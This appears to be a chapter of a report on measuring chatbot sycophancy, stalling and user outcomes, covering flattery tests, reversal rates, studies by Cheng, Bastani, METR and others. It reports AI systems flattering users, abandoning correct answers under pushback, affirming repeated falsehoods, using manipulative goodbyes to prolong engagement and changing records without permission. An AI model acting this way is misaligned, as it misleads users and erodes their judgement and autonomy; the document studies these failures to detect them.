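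*CoMPASS* (2026) uses simulated users to test whether chatbots reinforce *parasocial* behaviour, meaning one-sided feelings of a personal relationship. The simulated user keeps escalating even when the chatbot expresses caution or suggests talking to real people, and normally continues for a fixed number of turns. This shows whether a chatbot gives in under pressure, but not whether it would let someone leave, because the simulated user is instructed to stay.

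A goodbye is a more direct test, because the user has just said they want to stop. A reply that expresses hurt, raises a new question or hints at a secret works against that wish. Huang, Zhu and colleagues cite *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, a 2025 study by Julian De Freitas and others, as evidence that chatbots can use manipulative strategies to maximise engagement. The test still needs judgement, because an assistant that reminds Ana to attach the itemised bill before she leaves is also delaying her, but for her benefit.

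In real chat logs, some of these behaviours are associated with longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* found that the rest of a conversation was more than 50% longer on average after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. The analysis accounted for how far into the conversation each message came. But people who were already absorbed, and would have stayed longer anyway, may have prompted these claims.

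### When repetition is useful

Some conversations are repetitive because repetition helps the user. A student practising irregular verbs, for example, sends similar answers and receives similar corrections for half an hour. A measure based on embedding similarity would classify this conversation as circular, but the student's falling error rate would show progress.

Debugging can trigger the Stalling Index even when every turn helps. Suppose a program has eight possible faults and each turn rules out one, a gain of 0.125 per turn. After three turns on the same subject with a similarity of 0.9, the index is 0.30, which is above the threshold. At that similarity, the default settings flag any task that needs seven or more equal steps.

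Panagopoulos and colleagues suggest stronger damping for work that requires repeated, detailed questions. Raising λ from 5 to 8 would bring the debugging score to zero, while a real stall with a gain of 0.05 per turn would still score almost 0.5.

Confirmation before a risky step is another form of useful repetition. Before cancelling a flight, an agent should repeat the details and wait for a yes, even though this adds a turn and no new information. Bogavelli and colleagues use a separate judge to penalise agents that skip a required confirmation. That judge found at least one policy violation in 61% of conversations, and a common violation was changing a record without the caller's explicit permission. Penalising repetition without considering the risk of each step could make these unauthorised changes more common.

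A grieving person may tell the same story on several evenings and want only to be heard. The conversation has no list of subjects to complete, so a stalling score means very little. A detector for teaser endings still makes sense, because a person can want company without wanting to be kept from leaving.

False alarms can outnumber real stalls even when a detector is fairly accurate. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 conversations stall, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 10% of the rest. It will flag 45 stalled conversations and 95 productive ones, so about two-thirds of its warnings will be wrong. If the assistant ended conversations based on these warnings, it would interrupt many people like Ana. It is safer for the assistant to reread what the user has already provided before asking another question. That would have spared Ben two requests for his bill without interrupting Ana.

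## Detecting flattery that takes the place of help

An assistant that rereads the conversation will repeat itself less, but it can still flatter someone for an hour. Suppose Ben writes his own letter to the hospital, and the assistant praises its opening, then its tone, then the order of its arguments, then his patience. Each compliment is new and relevant. Because no subject comes up twice, the Stalling Index stays at zero, and twelve equally varied compliments would get the same GaussianIG score as Ana's twelve points, 4.16. They would score nothing on a checklist of required facts, where one exists.

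An assistant can also flatter users by giving them only facts that favour their side. Those facts can be accurate, new and on topic, and still leave out what the user most needed to hear. PsyPost describes an experiment with 1,183 people, one of a series, in which some agreeing chatbots supported the user's political view with facts and others offered only validation. Across the series, agreeing chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme.

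To find flattery, a tester has to check whether the assistant's approval depends on the work or on the person who wants the approval.

### Changing only the user's opinion

The simplest test keeps the work the same and changes what the user thinks of it:

1. Ask the assistant to score a letter out of 10, without giving an opinion.
2. In a new conversation, ask again and add "I really like this letter."
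3. In a third, add "I really dislike this letter."
4. Repeat each version several times, because replies vary by chance.
5. Subtract the average score in step 3 from the average in step 2.

If an assistant scores a letter 6 when the user gives no opinion, 8 when the user likes it and 5 when the user dislikes it, the user's opinion moved the score by 3 points. Moresapien's *AI Sycophancy* describes a study in which a model called the same argument strong when the user had signalled approval and weak when the user had signalled dislike. The test is easy enough that Hi, Bot's *It may just agree with you*, a short lesson for children, recommends a version of it.

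Testers don't need to know what score the letter deserves, because 8 and 5 can't both be right. But an assistant that gives every letter a 9 passes the test, because its flattery doesn't depend on what the user thinks. The test can also penalise good judgement, since a user's opinion is sometimes evidence. If a nurse doubts a dosage, for example, the assistant should look at it again. Testers can reduce this problem by using opinions given without reasons, from users who claim no expertise.

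A tester can check for flattery by telling an assistant about the same quarrel from each side. Mikah Sargent did this with GPT-6 and a made-up argument in TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026), to see whether the model would side with whoever was asking. If an assistant tells each of two flatmates that they are right and the other is wrong, at least one verdict is mistaken, even if no one can tell which.

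### Comparing the assistant with people

An assistant that approves of everything is easier to catch by comparing it with people who judged the same cases. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science* in March, did this with 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others. They collected 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered, either in popular Reddit comments or in advice columns. A language model then labelled each answer by whether it openly approved of what the user had done or planned, openly disapproved, or did neither. The score is

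action endorsement rate = open approvals ÷ (open approvals + open disapprovals)

According to the paper's abstract, the models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". News reports have interpreted this differently. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the models as 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm the user's view, while Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) describes them as twice as likely.

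The 49 is a difference in percentage points. In a 2025 preprint by Cheng and colleagues, people's endorsement rate for the advice requests was 39%, while the models' rates ranged from 77% to 94% and averaged 87%. The gap is 48 points, the same figure as in the results section of the *Science* paper. A relative increase of 49% would have put the models at 58%, lower than any of them scored. The models' average rate was about 2.2 times the human rate.

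That rate leaves out every answer that took no open position, which was most of them. The preprint's counts make it possible to put those answers back:

| | Openly approves | Openly disapproves | Neither | Endorsement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12% | 19% | 68% | 39% |
| Average of the 11 models | 25% | 3% | 72% | 87% |

Across all answers, the models approved 13 points more often than people, compared with 48 points when unclear answers were set aside. The larger difference was in disapproval, which people expressed about six times as often as the models, so a company that looked only for praise would miss much of the contrast. Cheng and colleagues had reason to set the unclear answers aside, because two trained students who labelled 800 answers agreed on only 49% when choosing among four labels, but on 84% when choosing between open approval and open disapproval.

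The second set of cases was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged the poster to be at fault in every case, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. One poster had left rubbish hanging from a branch in a park with no bins, and GPT-4o called the intention to clean up commendable. A model guessing at random would have sided with the poster in 50% of cases, so this result can't distinguish flattery from poor judgement. A tester would also need posts where the community sided with the poster, because a flattering model would approve of nearly all of those, while a model guessing at random would approve of half.

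The third set had 6,560 statements about doing something potentially harmful, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The endorsement rate averaged 47% and ranged from 22% to 71%. There were no human answers for comparison.

Popular Reddit comments are an imperfect standard because strangers have little reason to be gentle, and the most popular comment may be blunter than what a friend or counsellor would write. Cheng and colleagues got similar results for the Reddit disputes when they used paid crowdworkers as the standard, but they caution that their baselines largely reflect American norms. They ran the models between March and August 2025, and all of those models now have successors.

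### What people make of an agreeing assistant

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how agreement affects users. In the first two, participants imagined being in one of four disputes that Reddit users had judged to be the poster's fault, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the second varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written it. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot.

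| Agreeing reply compared with disagreeing reply | Imagined dispute, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined dispute, source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts than for imaginary ones, but still clear. Participants also preferred the chatbot that agreed with them. In the first experiment and the live chat, they were 13% more inclined to use it again for similar questions. They rated its competence 6–8% higher and its integrity 6–9% higher.

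All of these are self-reports on rating scales, collected right after a single session. Nobody checked whether participants apologised to anyone or came back to the chatbot. The closest evidence of behaviour is the message participants wrote to the other person in the imagined dispute. In that message, 75% of those who had read a disagreeing reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an agreeing one.

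The experiments had no neutral chatbot. In the live chat, the researchers instructed one version to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. Some of the 13% may therefore reflect dislike of being condemned rather than a taste for flattery. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts, so in some of them the chatbot that agreed with the user may have been right.

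Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment by Hall and Hart that *Computers in Human Behavior* published online in October 2026. In it, 438 people each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with a chatbot that validated their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default behaviour. People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed it more and were keener to use it again. Those who used the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts in more depth. The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one.

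Participants reported their own liking, enjoyment, wish to return and feeling of having learned. The length and depth of their messages were measured from the text, so they don't depend on what participants thought of the chatbot. But they don't measure learning, because people also write at length when they are defending themselves. A company would choose the validating chatbot if it judged the three by ratings or intended return visits, and the challenger if it judged them by message length, but it wouldn't know either way which had helped anyone with their relationship.

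Asking users whether an assistant is flattering them doesn't work reliably either. In the live chat, 7% of people with the agreeing chatbot spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those with the disagreeing one. Obvious flattery may be easier to notice. University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* reports an experiment on self-driving cars in which a chatbot could adapt its opinion to the user's, compliment them, or do both. People could often sense that a chatbot doing both was trying too hard to please them.

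### Pushing back without new evidence

An assistant may give an honest first answer and abandon it when the user objects. To test for this, a researcher asks a question with a known answer, keeps only the conversations in which the assistant gets it right, and then objects without giving a reason. The result is a *reversal rate*:

reversal rate = correct answers abandoned ÷ correct answers challenged

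If an assistant answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and abandons 20 of those correct answers when the user says "I don't think that's right", its reversal rate is 25%. The rate excludes the 20 wrong answers because changing them may be an improvement.

UNESCO and University College London ran a test of this kind on climate questions for a report they launched at the COP31 climate summit in November 2026. Illingworth (2026), in *I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist*, writes that the researchers challenged correct answers from 15 models, and that all 15 abandoned a significant share of them, mostly at the first objection. The report doesn't break these results down by model, so Illingworth tried three false claims on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in 27 conversations, and found that ChatGPT stopped correcting the error when the user claimed to be a scientist.

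Both tests used three kinds of pressure: plain disagreement, a false claim to be an expert, and invented evidence. Only plain disagreement tests for flattery alone. An assistant that can't look up a study has some reason to take a user's description of it seriously, so giving way to invented evidence may show gullibility rather than flattery.

Researchers can run a similar test on a model without an answer key by checking its answers against each other. Researchers who tested chatbots on films and books describe the method in The Laconia Daily Sun. A model first generates true and false statements about a film. In a separate conversation, it judges whether each one is true. The researchers then pretend to believe its false statements, for instance by mentioning how much they love a scene that doesn't exist. If the model accepts a statement it rejected in the second stage, the user's enthusiasm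 is probably why. According to RIT's *Research reveals which popular generative AI chatbots lie*, a follow-up nudge increased agreement with false claims by 28 percent, and the models sometimes praised the user for asking.

A model's written reasoning can provide the same kind of evidence. *Measuring LLM Sycophancy under Sustained Multi-Turn Pressure* (Huang, 2026) describes a benchmark called SPINE and reports that when a model's reply conceded the point, its reasoning often still contained the correct position, so the concession was not simply due to losing the answer. A company with access to the reasoning could flag every reply that contradicts it.

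### Agreement that grows over a conversation

Raising a single objection may not reveal whether an assistant will give way to a user who is wrong. In SPINE, a simulated user is persistently wrong and adapts its arguments to the assistant's replies for up to 25 turns. All four commercial systems and all three versions of a small open model were more likely to give way in longer conversations. Emotional appeals were the tactic most closely associated with giving way, and the adaptive user exposed more failures than scripts written in advance.

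The share of conversations in which a model has given way at least once can rise with each turn even if the model isn't becoming more agreeable. A model with a constant 3% chance of giving way at each turn will have done so at least once in 9% of conversations after 3 turns and in 53% after 25. To detect drift, a tester has to compare the rate of giving way at a late turn with the rate at an early one.

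A study in *Scientific Reports* allows that comparison. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that researchers repeated each of 100 false statements, such as "Cheese is green", 50 times in a single conversation with each of seven models. GPT-3.5 affirmed 3 of the 100 statements the first time and 18 the fiftieth time. It affirmed the falsehood in 12.3% of its 5,000 replies. The rate was 3.1% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, below 1.5% for the other newer models, and 0.08%, or four replies, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

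In some conversations, the AI alternated between accepting and rejecting the same statement, so the result could depend on when the tester stopped. The researchers also counted a reply as an affirmation if it rejected the statement but introduced another significant falsehood, which mixes sycophancy with ordinary error. In a second experiment, with increasingly argumentative prompts, DeepSeek-R1 appeared the easiest to persuade. The University of Arizona's *Study* attributes this mostly to sarcastic replies that the researchers could not interpret reliably.

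The third experiment suggests an easy way to detect flattery. The researchers took replies that had affirmed a falsehood and showed each one to the model that wrote it, in a new conversation. Four of the seven models corrected all of their own false replies. When a model rejects its own statement without the conversation history, that history probably caused the mistake. Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected none of its four false replies, so this check won't catch every error.

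Few people repeat a sentence 50 times, and all seven models are old. Evidence on whether newer models are better is mixed. According to the University of Cincinnati, as cited by TWiT, companies have made substantial changes since its researchers studied the problem. But a Stanford study described in Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* found that nearly half of the known weaknesses of language models disappear about 16 months after researchers first describe them, while sycophancy has become worse.

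A chatbot can become more agreeable even if the user never argues with it. Penn State describes research with MIT in which long conversations and stored details about the user made chatbots more likely to agree with people or mirror their views. The review *Playing with the dials of belief* discusses a less visible form of agreement, "perspective mimesis", in which the chatbot adopts the user's way of interpreting events. A monitor that counts agreements turn by turn could miss this, because the chatbot can do it without endorsing any particular claim.

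Counting agreements can also produce false alarms. Ana's assistant corrects her several times early on but hardly at all by turn 12, because her letter is good by then. A better method is to ask the same question twice, once in a new conversation and once at the end of the long one, and compare the answers. If nothing earlier in the long conversation is relevant to the question, a more favourable answer there suggests the assistant has adapted to the user.

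### Earned and unearned approval

An assistant should agree when the user is right, so a test that only counts reversals would favour an assistant that never changes its mind. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, found that each model they tested was unreliable in its own way when a conversation needed correcting. *Automating Clavien–Dindo classification with large language models in percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, a study of chatbots that graded complications after kidney stone surgery, measured justified changes of answer. After each wrong grade, the researchers asked the chatbot whether the correct one could apply, then calculated the share of wrong answers it revised.

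Subtracting the reversal rate from that share shows whether an assistant responds to being wrong or only to being contradicted:

| Assistant | Revises wrong answers | Abandons right answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives way | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Never gives way | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Gives way easily | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Reconsiders, then decides | 70% | 10% | 60 points |

Praise needs a similar check. Besides changing the user's opinion of a letter, a tester can damage the letter and see whether the score falls. Suppose an assistant gives these scores out of 10:

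| | User likes the letter | User dislikes the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Complete letter | 9 | 7 |
| Wrong account number, no date | 8 | 4 |

Repairing the letter raises the average score the assistant gives it from 6 to 8, while a favourable opinion from the user raises it from 5.5 to 8.5. Approval is mostly unearned when it depends more on the user's opinion than on the quality of the work. This test also detects an assistant that gives everything a 9, because its score won't fall when the letter gets worse.

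An assistant can criticize a user's work warmly, for example by saying "This step is wrong, but your first two are sound and you're close." A student who has failed at the same proof three times may give up without some encouragement, and then the correction is no use. A University of Michigan study, reported in Gadget's *What happens when AI disagrees with you?* (2026), found that people turned against chatbots that disagreed with them on social issues. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) found that most people preferred a sycophantic AI because it made them feel understood, not because its advice was better. That suggests an honest assistant could offer some of what they wanted. In the first experiment by Cheng and colleagues, the assistant's verdict changed how right people felt they were and how willing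 they were to make amends, but a warm tone did not. A detector should therefore score the verdict and not the tone.

Even accurate praise can take the place of help. When Ben pointed out the repeated blood test, the assistant praised his attention to detail and offered nothing else. He had indeed spotted something, so a detector that checked only whether the compliment was justified would pass that reply. To catch the problem, the detector must also measure whether the reply helped Ben make progress toward his goal.

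Often a detector can't tell whether the user deserves the assistant's agreement or praise. Someone who describes a quarrel with a sister gives only one side of it, and competent judges may disagree about a poem or a business plan. In such cases, a detector can still check whether the assistant's confidence goes beyond the evidence in the conversation. Ana found only one blood test in her records, so her assistant has grounds to tell her that the second charge is a mistake. Ben never checked his records. If his assistant tells him the same thing, it may well be right, but it is agreeing with him without evidence, and a better reply would ask him to check.

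## Measuring what happens to users after the conversation

Ben's transcript doesn't show whether the hospital ever removed the $310. Finding out requires looking outside the conversation, which researchers do in four main ways.

The strongest is a *randomised trial*, which works like an A/B test except that one group can go without the assistant. Suppose 200 patients have a duplicate charge on their bill, and a draw gives half of them access to an assistant. Six weeks later, the hospital has removed the charge for 60 of the 100 with access and 45 of the 100 without. The estimated effect is

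effect = average outcome with access − average outcome without access,

or 15 percentage points. The draw makes the two groups alike on average in patience, education and everything else, so the difference comes from the assistant or from luck. Trials are expensive, because researchers have to recruit people, withhold the assistant from some of them and wait. They also estimate only an average, so a trial can't show whether Ana would have got her money back without help.

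A *later test* measures what people can do without the assistant. A researcher could give Ana and Ben another faulty bill and see who spots the error. Such a test also measures any ability people had before using the assistant, so researchers usually combine it with random assignment.

A *follow-up question* is much cheaper. Asking "Did the hospital remove the charge?" six weeks later would distinguish Ana from Ben, who both clicked thumbs-up at the time. But the result depends on who replies. Suppose 500 of 1,000 users succeeded, and 30% of them reply, compared with 10% of the others. The company would receive 150 good reports and 50 bad ones, and conclude that 75% of its users succeeded. Even if everyone replied, it wouldn't know how many would have succeeded without the assistant.

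Researchers can also show people their own history with the assistant and ask whether they endorse it. This can reveal a habit that no single conversation would show, such as asking the assistant to settle every family quarrel. The method requires people to share private records, and it measures whether they approve of how they used the assistant, not whether they benefited.

### Learning: better practice, worse exams

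*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) reports a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey, who took part in four 90-minute maths sessions in autumn 2023. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely matched a practice problem.

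The researchers assigned each class to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their notes and textbook. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of full solutions. Teachers also gave GPT Tutor the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes.

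The table adds the estimated effect of each tool to the average score of students without AI:

| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

Compared with students who had no AI, those with GPT Base scored 48% higher in practice but 17% lower on the exam. Students with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher in practice and about the same on the exam. Yet the GPT Base students did not think they had learned less, and the GPT Tutor students thought it had improved their exam scores.

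An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, examines why GPT Base did harm. When the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it answered correctly only 51% of the time. If its faulty reasoning had misled students, they should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the ones it got wrong. Its errors did lower their practice scores, but the researchers found no evidence that errors of logic carried over to the exam. Most students with GPT Base had simply asked for answers, so it seems more likely that they copied them and missed the practice.

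Students sent more messages per problem to GPT Tutor than to GPT Base and spent 13% more time with it, because working through hints takes longer than copying a solution. In this case, more engagement accompanied better help, so a company that wanted short sessions would have chosen GPT Base, the harmful tool.

The exam came at the end of the same session, so the trial provides little evidence of what students remembered weeks later. It also can't separate the benefit of hints from that of accurate answers, because GPT Tutor had both.

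Later trials have been more encouraging. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), access to AI increased students' test-score gains from a learning session by roughly a quarter. A smaller benefit remained a week later. The students with AI did not rate their own knowledge any higher, so they did not notice the improvement, just as the students in Turkey had not noticed their loss.

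*One Click Away* describes a two-year trial in 18 middle schools in Tennessee. Students used the practice site Khan Academy with its AI tutor, Khanmigo, which coached them without giving answers. Being assigned to the programme raised maths scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations (a measure of how widely students' scores vary) over a school year. This average includes students who hardly used the programme. For a full year of active participation, the estimate was 0.14 standard deviations. Students received the site and the tutor together, so the gain can't be attributed to the tutor alone.

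### Work: feeling faster

Feelings can mislead experts as well as students. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, report a trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average. Chance then decided, task by task, whether they could use AI. The measure was

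change in time = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI − 1

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, after adjusting for how difficult they had expected each task to be.

Screen recordings showed that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and searching for information, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for replies and checking them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Yet retention on the AI code editor was high, and some developers said that working with AI took less effort. People may have good reasons to keep using a tool that doesn't save them time, so their continued use doesn't show that it does.

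These developers knew their projects unusually well, and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. Becker and colleagues warned against applying the result to other settings or to later models.

The result no longer describes the present. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 others, who completed more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the raw estimates in February:

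| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, later | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New recruits, later | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both later estimates suggest a speed-up, although neither interval rules out a slowdown. METR believes the true speed-up is probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to join, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

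A trial can miss a large benefit if developers choose which tasks to submit. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI would halve the time needed for five of them and make no difference to the rest. Using AI would save 25% of the total time. But if the developer submits only the five tasks on which AI makes no difference, the trial will find no effect.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off some developers. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and couldn't say how long each task had taken. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) concludes that recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable. On current evidence, AI probably saves experienced developers time, but these trials can't establish how much. The tools have also improved since the second trial.

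### Health: a capable model and an unaided user

A model may be able to answer a question correctly and still fail to help the person asking. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered randomised study in which the models did well when tested alone, but members of the public who used them did not.

Several things have to go right between a model's knowledge and a person's decision. Suppose a model identifies the right illness in 90% of cases when it has all the relevant symptoms. If only 60% of users mention those symptoms, and 70% of users who see the right answer recognise it and act on it, then the share who end up with the right answer is

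0.6 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.38, or 38%.

Improving the model from 90% to 100% would raise this to only 42%. Getting every user to mention the relevant symptoms would raise it to 63%, so a question from the assistant can help more than extra medical knowledge.

These figures are invented and rest on the assumption that a model that isn't told the right symptoms never guesses correctly. But they show why a company can't calculate an outcome from a benchmark score. It can't rely on the transcript either, because a judge may count the conversation as a success when the right illness appears in a list of five, even if the user left thinking they had one of the other four.

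### Wellbeing: who becomes lonely

When someone uses an assistant for company, there is no exam score or completed task to measure, so researchers have to ask how that person is doing. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI did this in a four-week trial, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). They asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked.

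People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the study lonelier, spent less time with other people, depended on the chatbot more and used it more compulsively. The researchers adjusted for participants' starting scores, but participants still chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have felt lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more, without the chatbot causing the loneliness.

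Average loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did the time people spent with others. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so the season or a holiday could have caused either change.

Random assignment allows a better comparison between versions. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the expressive voice and 4.4 with text, so the voice itself led to longer use. Yet among people who spent equal time with the chatbot, those with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those with text. This complicates the rule that longer use is bad. But comparing people with equal use gives weaker evidence than comparing the whole groups, because the version people received also affected how long they talked.

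Discussing personal topics was associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence on the chatbot. Among heavy users, time spent was more strongly linked to dependence in conversations on impersonal topics than in free conversation. A company that looked for dependence only among people seeking companionship could miss people who use the chatbot heavily for practical advice.

Participants used the chatbot for an average of 5.3 minutes a day, close to the minimum requested. The heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes, so the trial can't show what happens to people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

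### What people make of their own use

Records of real use show what people choose to do with an assistant, whereas in trials researchers usually make that choice. Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026), in *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, analysed 12,650 messages in 500 conversations between students and five AI tools on university science and computing courses. Four were meant to support learning, mostly by guiding students with questions and hints. The fifth, StudyChat, was an unrestricted assistant that students could use for all their coursework.

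OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled each student message as exploring a subject or seeking an answer. By these labels, 92% of StudyChat conversations were mainly answer-seeking, compared with 66.5% for the guided tools. A larger share of StudyChat conversations also counted as highly engaged, 58% against 47.5%. The engagement score combined the number of turns with how often students followed up, referred back to earlier points or acknowledged a reply.

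Kobler and colleagues conclude that the higher engagement went into extracting answers. But StudyChat's engagement score was 71%, and three of the four guided tools scored between 67% and 72%, so the scores were too similar to distinguish most of the tools.

Students' satisfaction was no better a guide. In a separate set of 100 rated conversations, the correlation between satisfaction and exploring was −0.02, so students were about equally satisfied whether they explored the subject or sought answers.

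Nobody compared the conversations with the students' grades, so the analysis can't show who learned less. A medical sciences tool for practising past exam questions had the lowest share of exploring messages, at 13%, but students who asked it for questions were using it as intended. The paper's abstract describes students asking for solutions to assignment questions copied word for word, but human raters saw no sign of reliance on assignments in 81% of the conversations they checked.

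Students might defend taking shortcuts to meet a deadline. To learn whether people approve of their own habits, researchers have to show them those habits. For *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), Cheng, Lam and colleagues built a tool that analyses a person's past conversations with ChatGPT or Claude and shows them the patterns. In September, they reported results from 52 people who had donated the labels for 140,834 messages, some dating back to December 2022.

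The researchers wanted to know whether people asking subjective personal questions handed the judgement over to the assistant. Someone who asks whether a boundary they set with a friend was unreasonable is treating the assistant as an "oracle", while someone who asks how different people might see it is not. The tool made the same distinction for understanding people, choosing what to do and writing messages, which gave eight roles in all.

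Before seeing the analysis, participants ranked the roles in which they used AI. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named their most frequent role, compared with the six or seven expected from guessing at random among the eight roles. People tended to overestimate how often they used the assistant to work things out for themselves. The share of oracle requests had risen over the years.

After seeing their history, 51 of the 52 users accepted the analysis as accurate. Asked how their use compared with what they wanted, 25 said it was about right, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 4 said less. Asked to name one change, 19 said they would rely on AI less as an oracle, while 7 wanted to use it more. One wrote that they "felt a little gross" when they saw the balance.

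A thumbs-up can't record this kind of regret, but there are reasons for caution. The tool labelled the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself". Few people would be proud of the first, so the labels may have steered participants, although the researchers tried to avoid steering them by asking beforehand only about the benefits of AI. They did not check later whether anyone had changed their habits. Handing over a decision also isn't always a mistake, since some people did it mainly when under stress.

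*LLMs as Oracles* also gives evidence that an assistant's behaviour affects how people use it later. The researchers reanalysed a three-week experiment that randomly assigned 1,015 people to a flattering, a challenging or a balanced chatbot. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the flattering chatbot, 5.5% to the challenging one and 4.4% to the balanced one. The share for the flattering chatbot rose during the experiment. Cheng and colleagues' earlier experiments on flattery lasted only one session, so they could not detect such a change.

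The wording of a question can also reverse people's preferences. A group of 200 paid raters preferred replies that supplied a verdict, but when asked which reply would help them develop their own interpretation, they preferred less definitive ones. Researchers therefore need to decide what they want to learn from a follow-up survey before they ask users whether a conversation was good.

### Which signals predicted the outcomes

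To find out which signals in a transcript predict how users will be doing a month later, a company could score thousands of conversations for stalling, flattery and information gain, then compare the scores with what users later knew or had achieved. That would be the most direct test, but there seems to be no published study of this kind. The nearest evidence comes from learning trials, and there is little of it.

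The most promising signal is whether people ask for help in understanding or for a finished product. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several trials in which researchers assigned access to AI at random and then looked at how people had used it:

- Shen and Tamkin found that software engineers who learned a new programming library with AI scored 17% lower on a later quiz. Those who stayed mentally involved kept more of their learning than those who delegated the work.
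- Liu and others, in trials with 1,222 people, found that AI improved immediate performance and harmed later performance without it. The harm was concentrated among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints.
- Contractor and Reyes found that access to AI raised the later scores of their 211 participants overall. The gains were concentrated among those who had asked it to explain concepts, while those who had it generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it.

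The three trials differ on whether AI helped on average, but in all of them the same way of using it went with better results. That makes the pattern more believable, although people in each trial chose how to use the assistant. A student who asks for an explanation may be more motivated and would have learned more with any tool. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) makes this point about Shen and Tamkin's trial of 52 developers, in which random assignment supports the average effect but not the comparison between ways of using AI. Bastani's trial helps because it randomly assigned some students a tool that withheld solutions.

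The amount of help people ask for is a weaker signal. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), researchers randomly varied the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. From the first phase to the last, when participants worked without AI, their rate of reward rose by 1.95 points for those who had never had AI, 1.66 for those who had faced a high cost for help, and 1.32 for those who had faced a low cost. This order is consistent with asking for help getting in the way of practice, but even the largest difference could easily be due to chance.

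Success during a session can also be a poor guide to learning. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with more than 6,000 middle-school students. In one version of the practice software, the goal was to answer three problems in a row correctly. More students achieved this, but the rule alone did not improve their results on a later test. Combining it with an AI tutor produced the most encouraging results, though these were only marginally significant.

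Engagement alone sometimes predicts learning. Kobler and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Vanzo and others of a homework tutor, in which the number of words and messages predicted how much students learned. But this may be because motivated students both write more and learn more.

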